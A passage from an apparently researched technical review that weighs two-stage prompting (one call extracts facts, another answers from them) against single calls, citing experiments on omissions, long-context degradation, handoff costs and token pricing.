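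Copying facts word for word from the source avoids much of this. In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) had Gemini Flash 2.0 extract the description of the crime from Slovak court judgments. A program then found the closest matching passage in each judgment and replaced the model's text with the court's exact words, or reported a failure if nothing matched closely enough. In a sample of 100 extracts, only 26 were exact copies before this step, though 97 were at least 95 per cent the same. The method guarantees that the words are in the source, but the extract may still be the wrong passage. It also doesn't work for facts that the listing model has to paraphrase or combine.

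### Dropping facts or choosing another list

When a checker flags a fact, the simplest response is to delete it, but this can leave the correct fact missing. In 87 of the 266 cases where Singh and Pawar's checks caught a false figure, the figure disappeared but the correct one did not replace it, even though the checker had supplied it.

Deleting true statements by mistake can cost more than deleting false ones gains. Gong and colleagues measured this with whole messages. Write g for the accuracy gained by removing a wrong message and l for the accuracy lost by removing a right one. If a share p of the messages a detector flags are really wrong, removal breaks even when

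p × g = (1 − p) × l, or p = l / (g + l)

On BIRD, a set of database tasks, removing a wrong message raised the score by 10.9 points and removing a right one lowered it by about twice as much, so the detector had to be right about 66 per cent of the time for removal to help overall. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, removing a wrong message raised the score by only 1.7 points, and the detector had to be right about 94 per cent of the time. Losing one fact from a list should usually do less harm than losing a whole message, but the gain from removing false facts must still be weighed against the loss from removing true ones.

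The other option is to write several lists and choose one. Gekhman and colleagues simulated this with their 100 traces per question by calculating how often a randomly chosen trace would give the right answer under three rules.

| Traces to choose from | SimpleQA-Verified, correct (%) | EntityQuestions, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Only those that contain facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
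| Only those whose facts are all correct | 31.3 | 59.8 |

Requiring the facts to be correct added only 1.1 and 1.4 points over accepting a trace with any facts. These gains are much smaller than the raw gaps of 15 and 39 points in the audit because selection chooses among traces for the same question, so it can't benefit from some questions being easier than others. Many of the traces also had no errors to begin with.

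In real use, the gain might be smaller still. The simulation left out 25 SimpleQA-Verified questions and 39 EntityQuestions questions for which at least one rule had no traces to choose from, and a pipeline that wrote five lists instead of 100 would more often have none to choose from. Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT write five passages per question and picked the one with the best combined score for factuality, relevance, coherence and new information. The share of correct answers rose from 43.45 to 44.28 per cent.

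## Extracting facts from a supplied text, and what gets left out

If every list omits a fact, choosing among the lists can't restore it. Omissions are most serious when the facts are extracted from a supplied text. A model that lists facts from memory adds information to a short question, but a model that extracts them from a contract or a medical record starts with a text containing everything the answer needs and keeps only part of that text.

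The listing model also has to judge relevance before the second model works out the answer. An exception near the end of a contract may look unimportant until a reader concludes that the general rule applies. A model with the whole contract can then go back to the exception, but one working from the list can't if the list omits it.

Researchers measure omissions with recall, which here means the share of needed facts that a list includes, not remembering a fact. Omissions add up as false facts do. If a list includes each needed fact with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it contains all of five needed facts only 59 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably somewhat higher because omissions are not independent, since a model that skips a paragraph misses every fact in it.

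### A project plan written from extracted facts

Freeman and colleagues at Trane Technologies, a heating and cooling company, had seen models silently drop requirements from complicated requests, and tried to fix this by splitting the work in two. They tested this with a request for a plan, in three stages called sprints, for a system that collects, processes and stores sensor data and makes it available to authorised users. Each task in the plan needed an effort estimate, acceptance criteria and a responsible team, among other details.

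One GPT-5 call listed the concrete requirements as bullet points, and a second call wrote a plan from them. Another call wrote a plan directly from the request. GPT-5 then compared the two plans for accuracy, clarity and directness. Over 100 runs, it rated the two-stage plan better in 34, equal in 25 and worse in 41.

The losing plans were well formed but incomplete. They most often lacked monitoring and alerts, an automated pipeline for testing and deploying code, documentation, and security hardening. Freeman and colleagues attribute these omissions to the extractor keeping the named parts of the system, such as the database, but losing system-wide concerns that the request had expressed as general constraints. The direct call still had the full request in its context.

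This explanation doesn't quite fit the request printed in the paper's appendix. The three-sentence request mentions access control and a security team, but not monitoring, automated deployment or documentation. The direct call must have added those itself, presumably because the request was for a "comprehensive" plan and such plans usually include them. A list of stated requirements is less likely to prompt such additions from the second call, whose instructions also prohibited adding information that neither the facts nor the request supported.

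GPT-5 judged the repaired version, which added the original request as a checklist, better than the direct plan in 8 of 10 runs, the same in one and worse in one. But the appendix conflicts with the main text here too, because its prompt for the first version already includes the original request. If the experiment used that prompt, both versions were facts-added, and the repair only added the words about a checklist.

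The results are also weaker evidence than they appear. A split of 41 to 34 could easily occur by chance if the two methods were equally good, so the first version may have been no worse than a single call. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 44 to 97 per cent. Every run used the same request, so the results show how much GPT-5's output varies on one task, not how well the method would do on others. The model also judged its own work, and the printed prompt labeled the two plans "control" and "method", which hints at which one was supposed to win.

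Model judges also have trouble noticing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested this on pairs of clinical notes, one clean and one with an error, usually an omission. The best single-call judge scored between 0.531 and 0.649 over three runs at telling the notes with omissions from their clean versions, while a pipeline that listed the facts first averaged 0.786. Freeman and colleagues' judge had an easier task because it saw two plans side by side, but it could still have missed anything that both plans left out. The clinical result also suggests that a fact list is useful for checking a finished answer for omissions.

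### Investor transactions in long price tables

Extraction can help a lot when people know in advance what the answer requires. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, built 588 test problems from real share prices. Each contains up to 30 days of prices for several companies, mixed with the purchases and sales of two to six invented investors. The model must work out which investor could have reached a profit target first or, in some problems, last.

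In one example, the target is a 1 per cent return, and each investor has sold Nvidia shares that do not yet have a purchase date. Michael has made $540.14 on his other trades but needs $623.19 to reach the target on them, so he is $83.05 short. He sold 69 Nvidia shares at $184.84 each. To cover the shortfall and earn 1 per cent on the cost of these shares, he needs to have bought them at $181.82 or less, and the price table first shows such a price on January 20. George could have paid up to $189.67, which was possible from December 29, and no date works for Kevin, so George wins. One wrong price or missed transaction can change the result.

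Jwalapuram and colleagues designed a pipeline by hand for these problems. One model call identifies the investors, the target and the rule for choosing a winner. An extractor then finds each investor's transactions and the relevant prices, and a calculator works out the required price from those extracts alone. Ordinary Python code runs the steps for all investors in parallel and compares the final dates.

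The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The vote takes the most common of five answers, each written with chain of thought.

| Model | One call | Vote over five calls | Expert-designed pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 22.1 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18.9 | 26.1 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5 | 48.5 | 57.0 | 96.5 |

GPT-5 went from solving about half the problems to nearly all of them. The pipeline cost $555 to run on the whole test, compared with $478 for the vote and $147 for single calls. GPT-4o gained almost nothing because it still made mistakes in both retrieval and calculation, even when given narrower tasks.

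The 39.5-point gain over the vote can't all be due to extraction. The designers also supplied the order of the calculations and used code for the final comparison, and the experiment had no comparison with a single GPT-5 call that could run code. It also isn't clear how much the shorter context helped. The paper describes the input as more than 50,000 tokens in one place, but its dataset statistics give an average of about 4,300, which GPT-5 should handle easily.

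The same paper tested systems that design their own division of labour, and the best of these gained only about 6 points over the vote with GPT-5, so splitting the work was not enough by itself. The hand-built extractor had a large advantage over the one in the planning experiment. Its designers had already solved the problem in general and could specify which dates and prices to find, which left it with little of the work of selecting relevant facts.

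### Telling the listing model what to look for

An older experiment, *Answering Questions in Stages* (Roegiest and Chitta, 2024), used about 200 contract clauses and four multiple-choice questions, each of which could have several correct options. In the two-stage versions, one model call was given the question and summarised the clause, and a separate call chose the options from that summary without access to the clause. The first call was shown the options in some of these versions but not in others.

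The table gives the percentage of clauses for which the model chose exactly the right options. The single-call column uses the simpler of two prompts, which did at least as well as the longer one in nearly every case.

| Model and question | One call | Two calls, options hidden at first | Two calls, options shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, change of control | 47 | 51 | 57 |
| GPT-4o, assigning the contract | 84 | 73 | 83 |
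| GPT-4o, required insurance | 51 | 51 | 58 |
| GPT-4o, force majeure | 68 | 54 | 68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, change of control | 55 | 50 | 66 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, assigning the contract | 81 | 84 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, required insurance | 51 | 44 | 54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, force majeure | 73 | 57 | 73 |

With the options hidden, the two-stage method scored on average about 5 points lower than a single call for GPT-4o and 6 points lower for GPT-4 Turbo. With the options shown, it scored on average 4 points higher for GPT-4o and 3 points higher for GPT-4 Turbo. Both models are now obsolete, and the test used so few clauses that the smaller differences may be due to chance.

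The drop was large on force majeure clauses, which excuse a party from its obligations after events such as wars or floods. Many of these clauses end with catch-all language about anything else beyond the party's control. GPT-4o recognised the catch-all in 98 per cent of the clauses that had one when it worked in a single call, but in only 67 per cent when it worked from a summary written without the options. When the first call was given the options, including "catch-all language", the figure rose to 100 per cent. The summaries written without the options probably kept the named events and dropped the general phrase, much the same loss that Freeman and colleagues describe.

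Showing the options in the first call can also leak the answer into the summary. Roegiest and Chitta found that the summaries often mentioned which options applied, and in one example the summary began by copying the correct option in full. This left little for the second call to do. Using a single call that explains each choice didn't work as a substitute, as it lowered GPT-4o's exact-match score on the change-of-control question by 15 points.

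A fixed form is a stricter way to tell the model what to extract, and it doesn't have to reveal any candidate answers. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) applies this to legal citations, which must follow a long, detailed American style manual. A model picks the type of citation and then fills in the fields for that type, and a program applies the manual's rules. Across six frontier models of the time, this did better than prompting a model to produce the citation directly.

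*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) uses a similar design for cancer treatment. In one case, the pipeline records the tumour's surgical removal, its mutation and how far it had spread. Rules from a clinical guideline then select a post-surgical drug treatment, and the plan includes the same drug that the patient's doctor named. Forms make some omissions visible as empty fields, but the pipeline still has to handle them. The version tested filled missing values with defaults, which could introduce unchecked assumptions, whereas a safer version would stop and request the missing information.

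### Drafting the answer before choosing the evidence

If relevance is hard to judge without an answer, a pipeline can draft the answer first. Two teams took opposite approaches in ArchEHR-QA, a competition in which systems answer patients' questions from the notes of their hospital stay. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) describes an evidence-first system that went through the notes five times, kept the sentences that at least three passes marked as essential, and wrote the answer from those alone.

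Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 write one or more candidate answers that cited sentences from the notes. The model then classified every sentence in the notes given those candidates, and a final call wrote the answer from the selected sentences. They argue that it is easier to identify which sentences a given answer relies on than to judge relevance without an answer to refer to.

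Their system came third at finding evidence, but it missed a third of the essential sentences in the 47 test cases (67 per cent recall). Of the sentences it selected, 59 per cent were essential. If the omissions were independent, the system would find all three sentences required for an answer only 30 per cent of the time. These results come from the combined vote of seven configurations, which scored about 3 points higher on F1 than the best single run.

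The result doesn't show whether drafting first helped, because Arvan and colleagues changed other settings between runs and didn't test the order of the steps separately. Drafting first may also preserve the draft's mistakes. Under their prompt, a sentence was essential only if the candidate answers would be unsupported without it, so a sentence that every candidate had overlooked would not qualify. Using several candidates reduces this risk, but candidates from the same model may well overlook the same things.

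### Long documents

The main reason to accept some omissions is that models often use long texts less well than short ones. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, showed that this happens even when the model can find everything it needs. They inserted irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the facts and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy dropped by 24.2 per cent. Scores also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler.

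Du and colleagues had models recite the relevant evidence, then answer from that recitation in a new prompt. For grade-school mathematics problems padded with essays to about 26,000 tokens, this raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. Mistral-7B scored 70.6 per cent when asked directly without padding, so extraction recovered most of the accuracy lost to padding. GPT-4o gained much less. On questions that required finding facts among many documents, its score rose from 68.4 to 72.4 per cent at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2 to 65.4 per cent at 128,000.

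The mathematics test made extraction unusually easy because all the evidence was in one block at the start of the input. On the multi-document questions, Du and colleagues left out the results for the open models because these models scored below the single-call baseline when they failed to find the evidence. The models whose performance drops most on long inputs may therefore also be the least able to extract evidence from them.

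In *SciEGQA* (2025), a set of questions about scientific papers, accuracy rose as the input narrowed from the whole paper to the right page to the exact region containing the evidence. The dataset's annotations supplied those regions, so the result shows what near-perfect selection could achieve, and inaccurate regions could remove the advantage.

*Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) shows that the right amount of text depends on the question. Models identified a paper's hypothesis better from the top five passages supplied by a search component than from the full text, by about 0.11 on F1 in the best setup. For the statistical evidence behind the hypothesis, they scored 0.20 with a standard search component's top five passages, 0.23 with ten, 0.25 with twenty and 0.24 with the full text. A hypothesis usually fits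 in a sentence or two, whereas the statistics may be spread over several tables and paragraphs. With perfectly chosen passages, the evidence score was between 0.47 and 0.55, so better selection would help far more than passing on more text.

Extracting facts first may not improve answers about short documents. *G-SHARE* (2026), a system that diagnoses human error from incident reports, scored 83.3 per cent with and without a separate stage for extracting evidence. Its developers suggest this is because the reports were short and simple, and current models already pick out the important evidence while they reason. They kept the stage as an option because it makes the diagnosis easier to follow.

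*EviSearch* (2026), which extracts results from reports of clinical trials, was 91.7 per cent accurate, only 2.7 percentage points better than a single pass with the same model. Its main advantage is that every value comes with a page number and a supporting quotation. These quotations also need checking, because *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that text a model presents as a quotation can appear to come from the source without matching it.

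### Facts-only and facts-added designs compared

Whether to withhold the source depends on how often the list is complete. Write u for the probability that the list contains everything the answer needs. Let A be the accuracy of a single call with the whole source, B the accuracy with a complete list alone, and C the accuracy with an incomplete list. A facts-only pipeline beats the single call when

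u × B + (1 − u) × C > A, or u > (A − C) / (B − C)

For Mistral-7B on the padded mathematics problems, A is 35.5 per cent, and a reasonable estimate of B is 70.6 per cent, the model's accuracy on unpadded problems. If an incomplete list always leads to a wrong answer, C is zero, and extraction has to succeed only about half the time to match A. A hypothetical stronger model might score 90 per cent with the whole source, 93 with a complete list and 20 with an incomplete one. Extraction would then have to succeed about 96 per cent of the time. As models get better at using long inputs, a facts-only design can improve accuracy by less, and extraction has to succeed more often for there to be any improvement. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models a related trade-off for tasks with many steps.

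| Problem | Facts-only | Facts-added |
|---|---|---|
| Source is long or distracting | answering model sees only the list | full source stays in the prompt |
| List omits a needed fact | lost, unless the answering model knows it | answering model can find it in the source |
| List contains a false fact | answering model can't check the source | it can check, but may copy the error anyway |
| Cost of the second call | low, since the prompt is short | high, since the model reads the source again |

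A facts-added design protects against omissions only if the answering model goes back to the source. A tidy list may make that less likely, which is a reason to label the list as possibly incomplete and tell the model to check the source for anything missing. Freeman and colleagues' checklist instruction does this, but their ten runs are weak evidence that it works.

A facts-only design can still give the second model the question, as Du and colleagues' method does. This is a sensible default because instructions are usually short, so leaving them out barely shortens the prompt. Freeman and colleagues' request, as printed, was about 75 words, so a facts-only design risked losing requirements for little reduction in length. With a source of several hundred pages, it makes more sense to give the second model the full request, the list of facts and the passages they came from.

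Longer pipelines may compress the same material more than once. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models and found that all of them lost something when one instance handed its work to the next. Most of the loss came from summarizing earlier summaries, and it disappeared when the model wrote each summary from the full record. A pipeline that needs a second fact list should therefore extract it from the original source, even if the answering model never sees that source.

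## Comparisons with a single call given the same computation

A listing model and an answering model together usually write more text than one model answering alone, and extra text can raise accuracy even when it is meaningless, as the filler experiments with Gemini-2.5-Flash showed. Comparing two calls with one is therefore a fair test of the split only if the single call can think for as long as both calls combined. If each of the two stages gets 500 thinking tokens, the single call should get 1,000.

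Asking for only the answer doesn't guarantee that a model will answer without reasoning, either. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared requested direct answers with forced ones, for which they wrote the opening of the answer and let the model add at most 16 tokens. When they asked 29 open models for only the final answer to grade-school mathematics problems, 43 per cent of the replies exceeded 16 tokens, and most of these longer replies contained reasoning. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen4-Max, a recent flagship model from Alibaba, gained 2.7 points from chain of thought on competition mathematics over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced ones.

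Almost every reply to the grade-school problems was long when the prompt didn't mention working. PREP's simplest baseline also used a prompt of this kind, so its models may have reasoned in their replies too, although models probably write out their working more for mathematics than for trivia. If they did reason, PREP's small gain over this baseline was over answers that already contained some reasoning.

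### Why a message can't add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that with equal computation, one call should do at least as well as several. Write Y for the correct answer, C for everything available to the single call, and M for the message that one call in a pipeline passes to the next. In two-stage prompting, M is the fact list. The argument has four steps:

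1. The pipeline makes M from C. It may do so with some randomness, but it has no other source of information about Y.
2. M therefore can't contain more information about Y than C does, or I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;C). Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This result is called the data processing inequality.
3. Take any rule for answering from M. A reader of C can copy it by first writing M from C, exactly as the pipeline would, and then applying the same rule. This reader is right equally often.
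4. The best possible reader of C is therefore wrong no more often than the best possible reader of M.

Suppose a question about a contract has four possible answers, all equally likely to someone who hasn't read the contract. The full contract provides the 2 bits of information needed to identify the correct answer. A fact list that keeps the general rule but omits an exception might provide only 1 bit, which narrows the answer to two options, so even a perfect reader of that list would be wrong half the time.

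The argument depends on what Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization", because step 4 compares the best possible readers. A real model may overlook the exception in a long contract. It then works from a damaged version of C, which the inequality doesn't compare with M. A short, accurate list could well be better than that damaged version.

The argument shows very little about recalled facts. "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?" has one correct answer, so a perfect reader of the question would always get it right, with or without a fact list. A list adds no information in this sense, but it can still help a real model recall the answer, just as chain of thought often raises accuracy without adding information to the question.

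The argument is strongest against facts-only designs that use extracted facts. In a facts-added design, the answering model still has all of C, so the inequality doesn't favor either method. A different listing model may also supply facts that the answering model lacks. The argument doesn't account for this benefit because it considers only one shared context.

### One call against five pipelines

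Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on FRAMES, whose questions each require several facts, and on the MuSiQue questions that chain four facts together. The prompts contained only the question, so the models had to recall the facts. They used Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro, all from 2025. Each system had a total budget of 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens, used in one call or divided among several.

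In the sequential pipeline, a planner breaks the question into steps, and a separate call carries out each step with an equal share of the budget. Each of these calls receives the question, the plan and all earlier outputs. A final call assembles the answer and is told not to solve the question itself. In the roles design, a solver, a fact extractor, a sceptic and a second solver each get a quarter of the budget, and a final call combines their outputs. The other three pipelines use parallel subtasks, a debate, or a choice among independent answers.

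None of the five uses one model to list the facts and a second to answer from them. The roles design comes closest, but it gives the extracted facts only to the last call, not to the solvers.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the four models and two datasets.

| Thinking-token budget | One call | Sequential | Roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
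| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

At thinking budgets of 500 tokens or more, the single call had the highest average. At 100 tokens the pipelines in the table led by more than 7 points, but most of that lead comes from the Gemini models, which do not keep strictly to a thinking budget. On FRAMES with a budget of 100, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 65.4 per cent with the sequential pipeline and 36.8 with one call, but its reported thinking tokens were 281 in the pipeline and 84 in the single call. On the two open models, which kept to the budget, the sequential pipeline led by only about 2 points at 100 tokens and trailed by about 5 at 1,000.

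The near tie at 10,000 tokens isn't an equal comparison either, because the models didn't have to use their whole budget. On FRAMES, Qwen3 used an average of 1,307 thinking tokens in one call and 4,850 in the roles design, but its score rose only from 26.3 to 27.1 per cent. The pipelines did score higher than one call in some combinations, such as debate with Gemini-2.5-Pro on MuSiQue at 5,000 tokens. Debate scored 47.0 per cent there, compared with 41.9 for one call, but its reported thinking-token count was about three times as high.

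Tran and Kiela also compared one call with the sequential pipeline on several Gemini versions, with no limit on thinking. The newest version, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, scored about the same on MuSiQue with one call (49.1 per cent) as with the pipeline (48.9 per cent).

### Answers found and then lost

The single call did better than the sequential pipeline partly because the pipeline sometimes found the correct answer but left it out of its final answer. With Gemini-2.5-Flash and a budget of 1,000 tokens, only the single call was right on 124 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, and only the pipeline was right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the pipeline's thinking but not in its final answer. The same happened with the single call in 9 of the 72.

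The pipeline's thinking mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single call's. Tran and Kiela conclude that it explored more but drifted further from the question. A fact list can lose information in similar ways, since the listing model may produce the right fact in its thinking but leave it off the list, or the answering model may fail to use it. But the pipeline and the single call were right on partly different questions. At least one of them was right on 39 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the single call alone, though a user would have to know which answer to trust.

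To test what happens when a model can't use its context perfectly, Tran and Kiela damaged Qwen3's thinking before it wrote each answer. Without damage, the single call scored 26.0 per cent on MuSiQue and the sequential pipeline scored 22.9. Hiding 70 per cent of the words in the thinking put the pipeline ahead, 23.1 to 22.0, and replacing 70 per cent of the tokens with random ones put it ahead, 22.5 to 20.0. At 30 per cent, the single call still led in both tests. It also stayed ahead after the heaviest deletions and when irrelevant sentences were added.

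The pipeline's leads over the single call are small. Its accuracy hardly changed when the program damaged the reasoning inside each call, perhaps because the outputs passed between calls stayed intact. Random words in a model's own reasoning are also a poor substitute for a long contract. The test supports the idea that splitting can help when a model's context is hard to use, but it doesn't measure how long a source must be before that happens.

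### When a handoff is worth its cost

Anchan and Sen developed a model that can estimate this from measurements. It applies to a task of L steps that succeeds only if every step does. Let ε(c) be the chance that a step fails when the context contains c tokens, and define

g(c) = −log(1 − ε(c))

When ε is small, g(c) is almost equal to ε. The sum of g over all the steps is the negative logarithm of the probability that the whole task succeeds, so a lower sum means the task is more likely to succeed.

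A single conversation starts with c₀ tokens and grows by k tokens per step. A split system gives each step after the first to a new instance, which sees the task and a summary of s tokens. Each handoff also has a cost h, for the information that the summary loses. The advantage of splitting is then

D(L) = Σ_{t=2}^{L} [g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k)] − (L − 1)h

The term in brackets is the single conversation's extra risk at step t due to its longer context. Anchan and Sen call this term the attention tax and call h the handoff tax. Splitting is better when D(L) is positive. If accuracy doesn't depend on context length, the bracketed terms are zero and handoffs can only do harm, as Tran and Kiela conclude.

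If g rises in a straight line with slope λ, splitting wins when

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

In Anchan and Sen's illustration, λ is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per token, each step adds 400 tokens, a summary has 300 tokens and h is 0.02. The right-hand side is 21.5, so splitting the task helps once it has at least 22 steps. But handing off after every step is wasteful. For long tasks, the best number of steps per instance is roughly √(2h/(λk)), which is between four and five here.

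Two-stage prompting has only one handoff, so the benefit of that handoff must outweigh its drawbacks. With the same invented slope, replacing a 20,000-token source with a 300-token list lowers g for the answering step by about 0.10. A facts-only design would then be worthwhile if using the list lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than about 9 per cent. Leaving out a 100-token request, about the length of Freeman and colleagues', lowers g by only 0.0005, so almost any omission cancels the benefit.

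How much the failure rate rises with context length depends on the task and on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b arithmetic problems after varying amounts of irrelevant prose. The model's error rate barely changed, from 5.5 per cent with about 100 tokens of context to 6.0 per cent with about 63,000. But at 63,000 tokens, 25.5 per cent of its replies omitted the answer line requested at the top of the prompt. Of these 51 replies, 47 still gave the correct number. A program that looks for the answer line would count all 51 as wrong, and a user might conclude that the model needed a shorter context. Repeating the instruction next to the question might fix most of them without a second call.

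### A ledger too long for one conversation

Anchan and Sen then tested their model on a task where each step depends on earlier ones. gpt-oss-20b had to track an account's running balance through deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees, holds, releases and reversals. A release or reversal gave only the identifier of an earlier transaction, so the model had to find the amount in its context or in a note. Each transaction added about 400 tokens.

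In the single conversation, 2.7 per cent of steps failed when the context was under 2,000 tokens, 18.5 per cent at 13,000 to 16,000, and about 71 per cent at 36,000 to 45,000. Length may not explain the whole rise, because a long conversation also contains more of the model's earlier mistakes. For example, a wrong balance makes every later percentage fee wrong.

The split system gave each instance five transactions, then asked it for a note of about 225 words with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. A new instance continued from that note. Anchan and Sen used the failure rates and a separate measurement of the handoff tax to calculate that splitting should start to do better at a depth of about 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. They ran both systems on 100 ledgers at each of three greater depths.

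| Transactions | Correct final balance, one conversation (%) | Correct final balance, split (%) | Tokens written, one conversation | Tokens written, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 64 | 806 | 1,611 |
| 50 | 4 | 18 | 2,873 | 4,797 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10,046 | 10,195 |

The split system did better than the unsplit one at all three depths. At 20 transactions it wrote twice as many tokens, because both systems had the same limit per step and the split system also wrote notes. At 100 transactions the two wrote almost the same amount, and the split system read a tenth as many input tokens (0.2 million per ledger instead of 2.0 million). The result at 100 transactions is good evidence that splitting can improve performance without extra computation, even though both systems usually failed.

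The model also predicted, to within 9 percentage points, how often each system would complete a ledger without errors in the steps it covered. This accuracy is less impressive because Anchan and Sen settled some details of the analysis after all the runs were complete. They didn't test any depth near 10, where the model predicted the crossover. The experiment used one small language model with little reasoning, on a task that ordinary code would do perfectly. As with the investor transactions, the designers knew in advance what the next call would need, whereas a listing model often has to guess.

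The estimated handoff tax was lower for longer notes, at 0.077 for notes averaging 137 tokens, 0.036 for 183 tokens and 0.015 for 255 tokens, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish a trend. *TeamGym* (2026) gives clearer evidence from group decisions in which each agent has only part of the information. Raising the message limit from 32 to 128 tokens raised the success rate from 55.3 to 78.6 per cent, and a limit of 256 brought no further gain. A very short fact list probably loses too much to justify the tokens it saves, but making the list longer stops helping once it contains what the next call needs.

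### What an extra call costs

Matching thinking tokens doesn't match the bill, because a second call also has to read its prompt. Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, give the price of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, as $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Suppose the source has 20,000 tokens, the fact list 500 and the answer 200, and that both methods use 1,000 thinking tokens in total. Ignoring the short question, the costs per answer are:

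| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 20,000 | 1,200 | 2.0 |
| Two calls, facts-only | 20,500 | 1,700 | 2.3 |
| Two calls, facts-added | 40,500 | 1,700 | 3.8 |

The facts-added design uses almost twice as much computation as one call, mainly because it reads the source twice. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) describes a two-stage method that avoids some of this repetition. Its second call continues the first conversation, so the system can reuse its earlier processing and read only the new text. PREP starts a new conversation, so it can reuse that processing only if both prompts begin with the same long source and the provider stores the processed text. The answering model also can't start until the list is finished, so the user waits longer.

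Two calls can use fewer tokens than one. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) replaced a single call that read a full catalogue of components with one call that chose from a short menu and another that read only the chosen entries. This change and a more compact output format together cut token use to about 56% of the original. The saving depended on having a short menu, which contracts and medical records lack.

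Nolasque and colleagues compared two systems on 1,000 questions about financial reports, using GPT-5.4 mini. Their budgets counted both input and output tokens, with input tokens weighted by their lower price. One system retrieved passages and answered in a single call. The other planned its searches, drafted answers, checked them with a program and sometimes repaired them. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single call answered 18 per cent of the questions correctly, while the longer pipeline almost always ran out of tokens before answering. At 1,500 tokens, the pipeline scored 24 per cent and the single call 20.6 per cent. At the highest budgets, the pipeline scored about 44 per cent and the single call about 40 per cent.

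That result is weak evidence against Tran and Kiela because the single call could never write more than 256 tokens. A larger budget let it read more passages but not reason at greater length. The pipeline also had a program that could catch arithmetic errors. The experiment shows that a pipeline needs a minimum budget to work at all, but not that it would beat a single call that could use the same number of tokens for reasoning.

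### Models that always reason first

The newest models often no longer allow a single call without reasoning. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support the setting that turns reasoning off. For these models, the alternative to a two-stage prompt is a single call that can already list facts before answering.

Telling reasoning models how to think seems to add little. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, found that step-by-step instructions gave these models only marginal gains while taking 20 to 80 per cent more time. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested instructions to commit to an answer, consider alternatives or think more on a model trained to reason about chemical reactions. None improved accuracy, and most lowered it slightly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*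 recommends describing the desired result and leaving the method to the model unless every step is required. It warns that detailed procedures left over from older prompts can narrow the model's search or make its answers mechanical.

This evidence is about instructions within one call. A separate call also changes the model's context, and the ledger experiment suggests that this still matters when the context is long and each step depends on it. No published test appears to have compared two-stage prompting with a single call that uses the same number of thinking tokens on a model from the second half of 2026.

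The nearest tests use teams of agents, and their results are mixed. In *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol planned eight electricity systems both as a single agent and as several agents. The multi-agent plans cost the same as the single-agent plans in five cases and slightly more in the other three. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) tested the older GPT-4.1 on ten benchmarks and found gains on some tasks and losses on others. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found stronger support for extra calls at large computation budgets. The methods they tested gained up to 7.1 points over chain of thought on a broad set of exam questions, using 20 times the computation, and multi-agent methods kept improving after majority voting had levelled off.

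Teams have a clearer advantage on long tasks with an automatic scorer. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents running on Qwen3.8-27B on tasks such as speeding up code and completing formal proofs. On a machine-learning task, one agent averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents that shared notes for 6 hours, using the same total computation as one agent for 12, raised the average by 5.4 points. Adding a manager to assign the work made larger teams worse. These agents could test each idea against the scorer and post what worked, whereas a listing model normally gets one attempt and no score. The advantage may therefore depend more on that feedback than on having a second instance.

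## Whether answers become more consistent and easier to check

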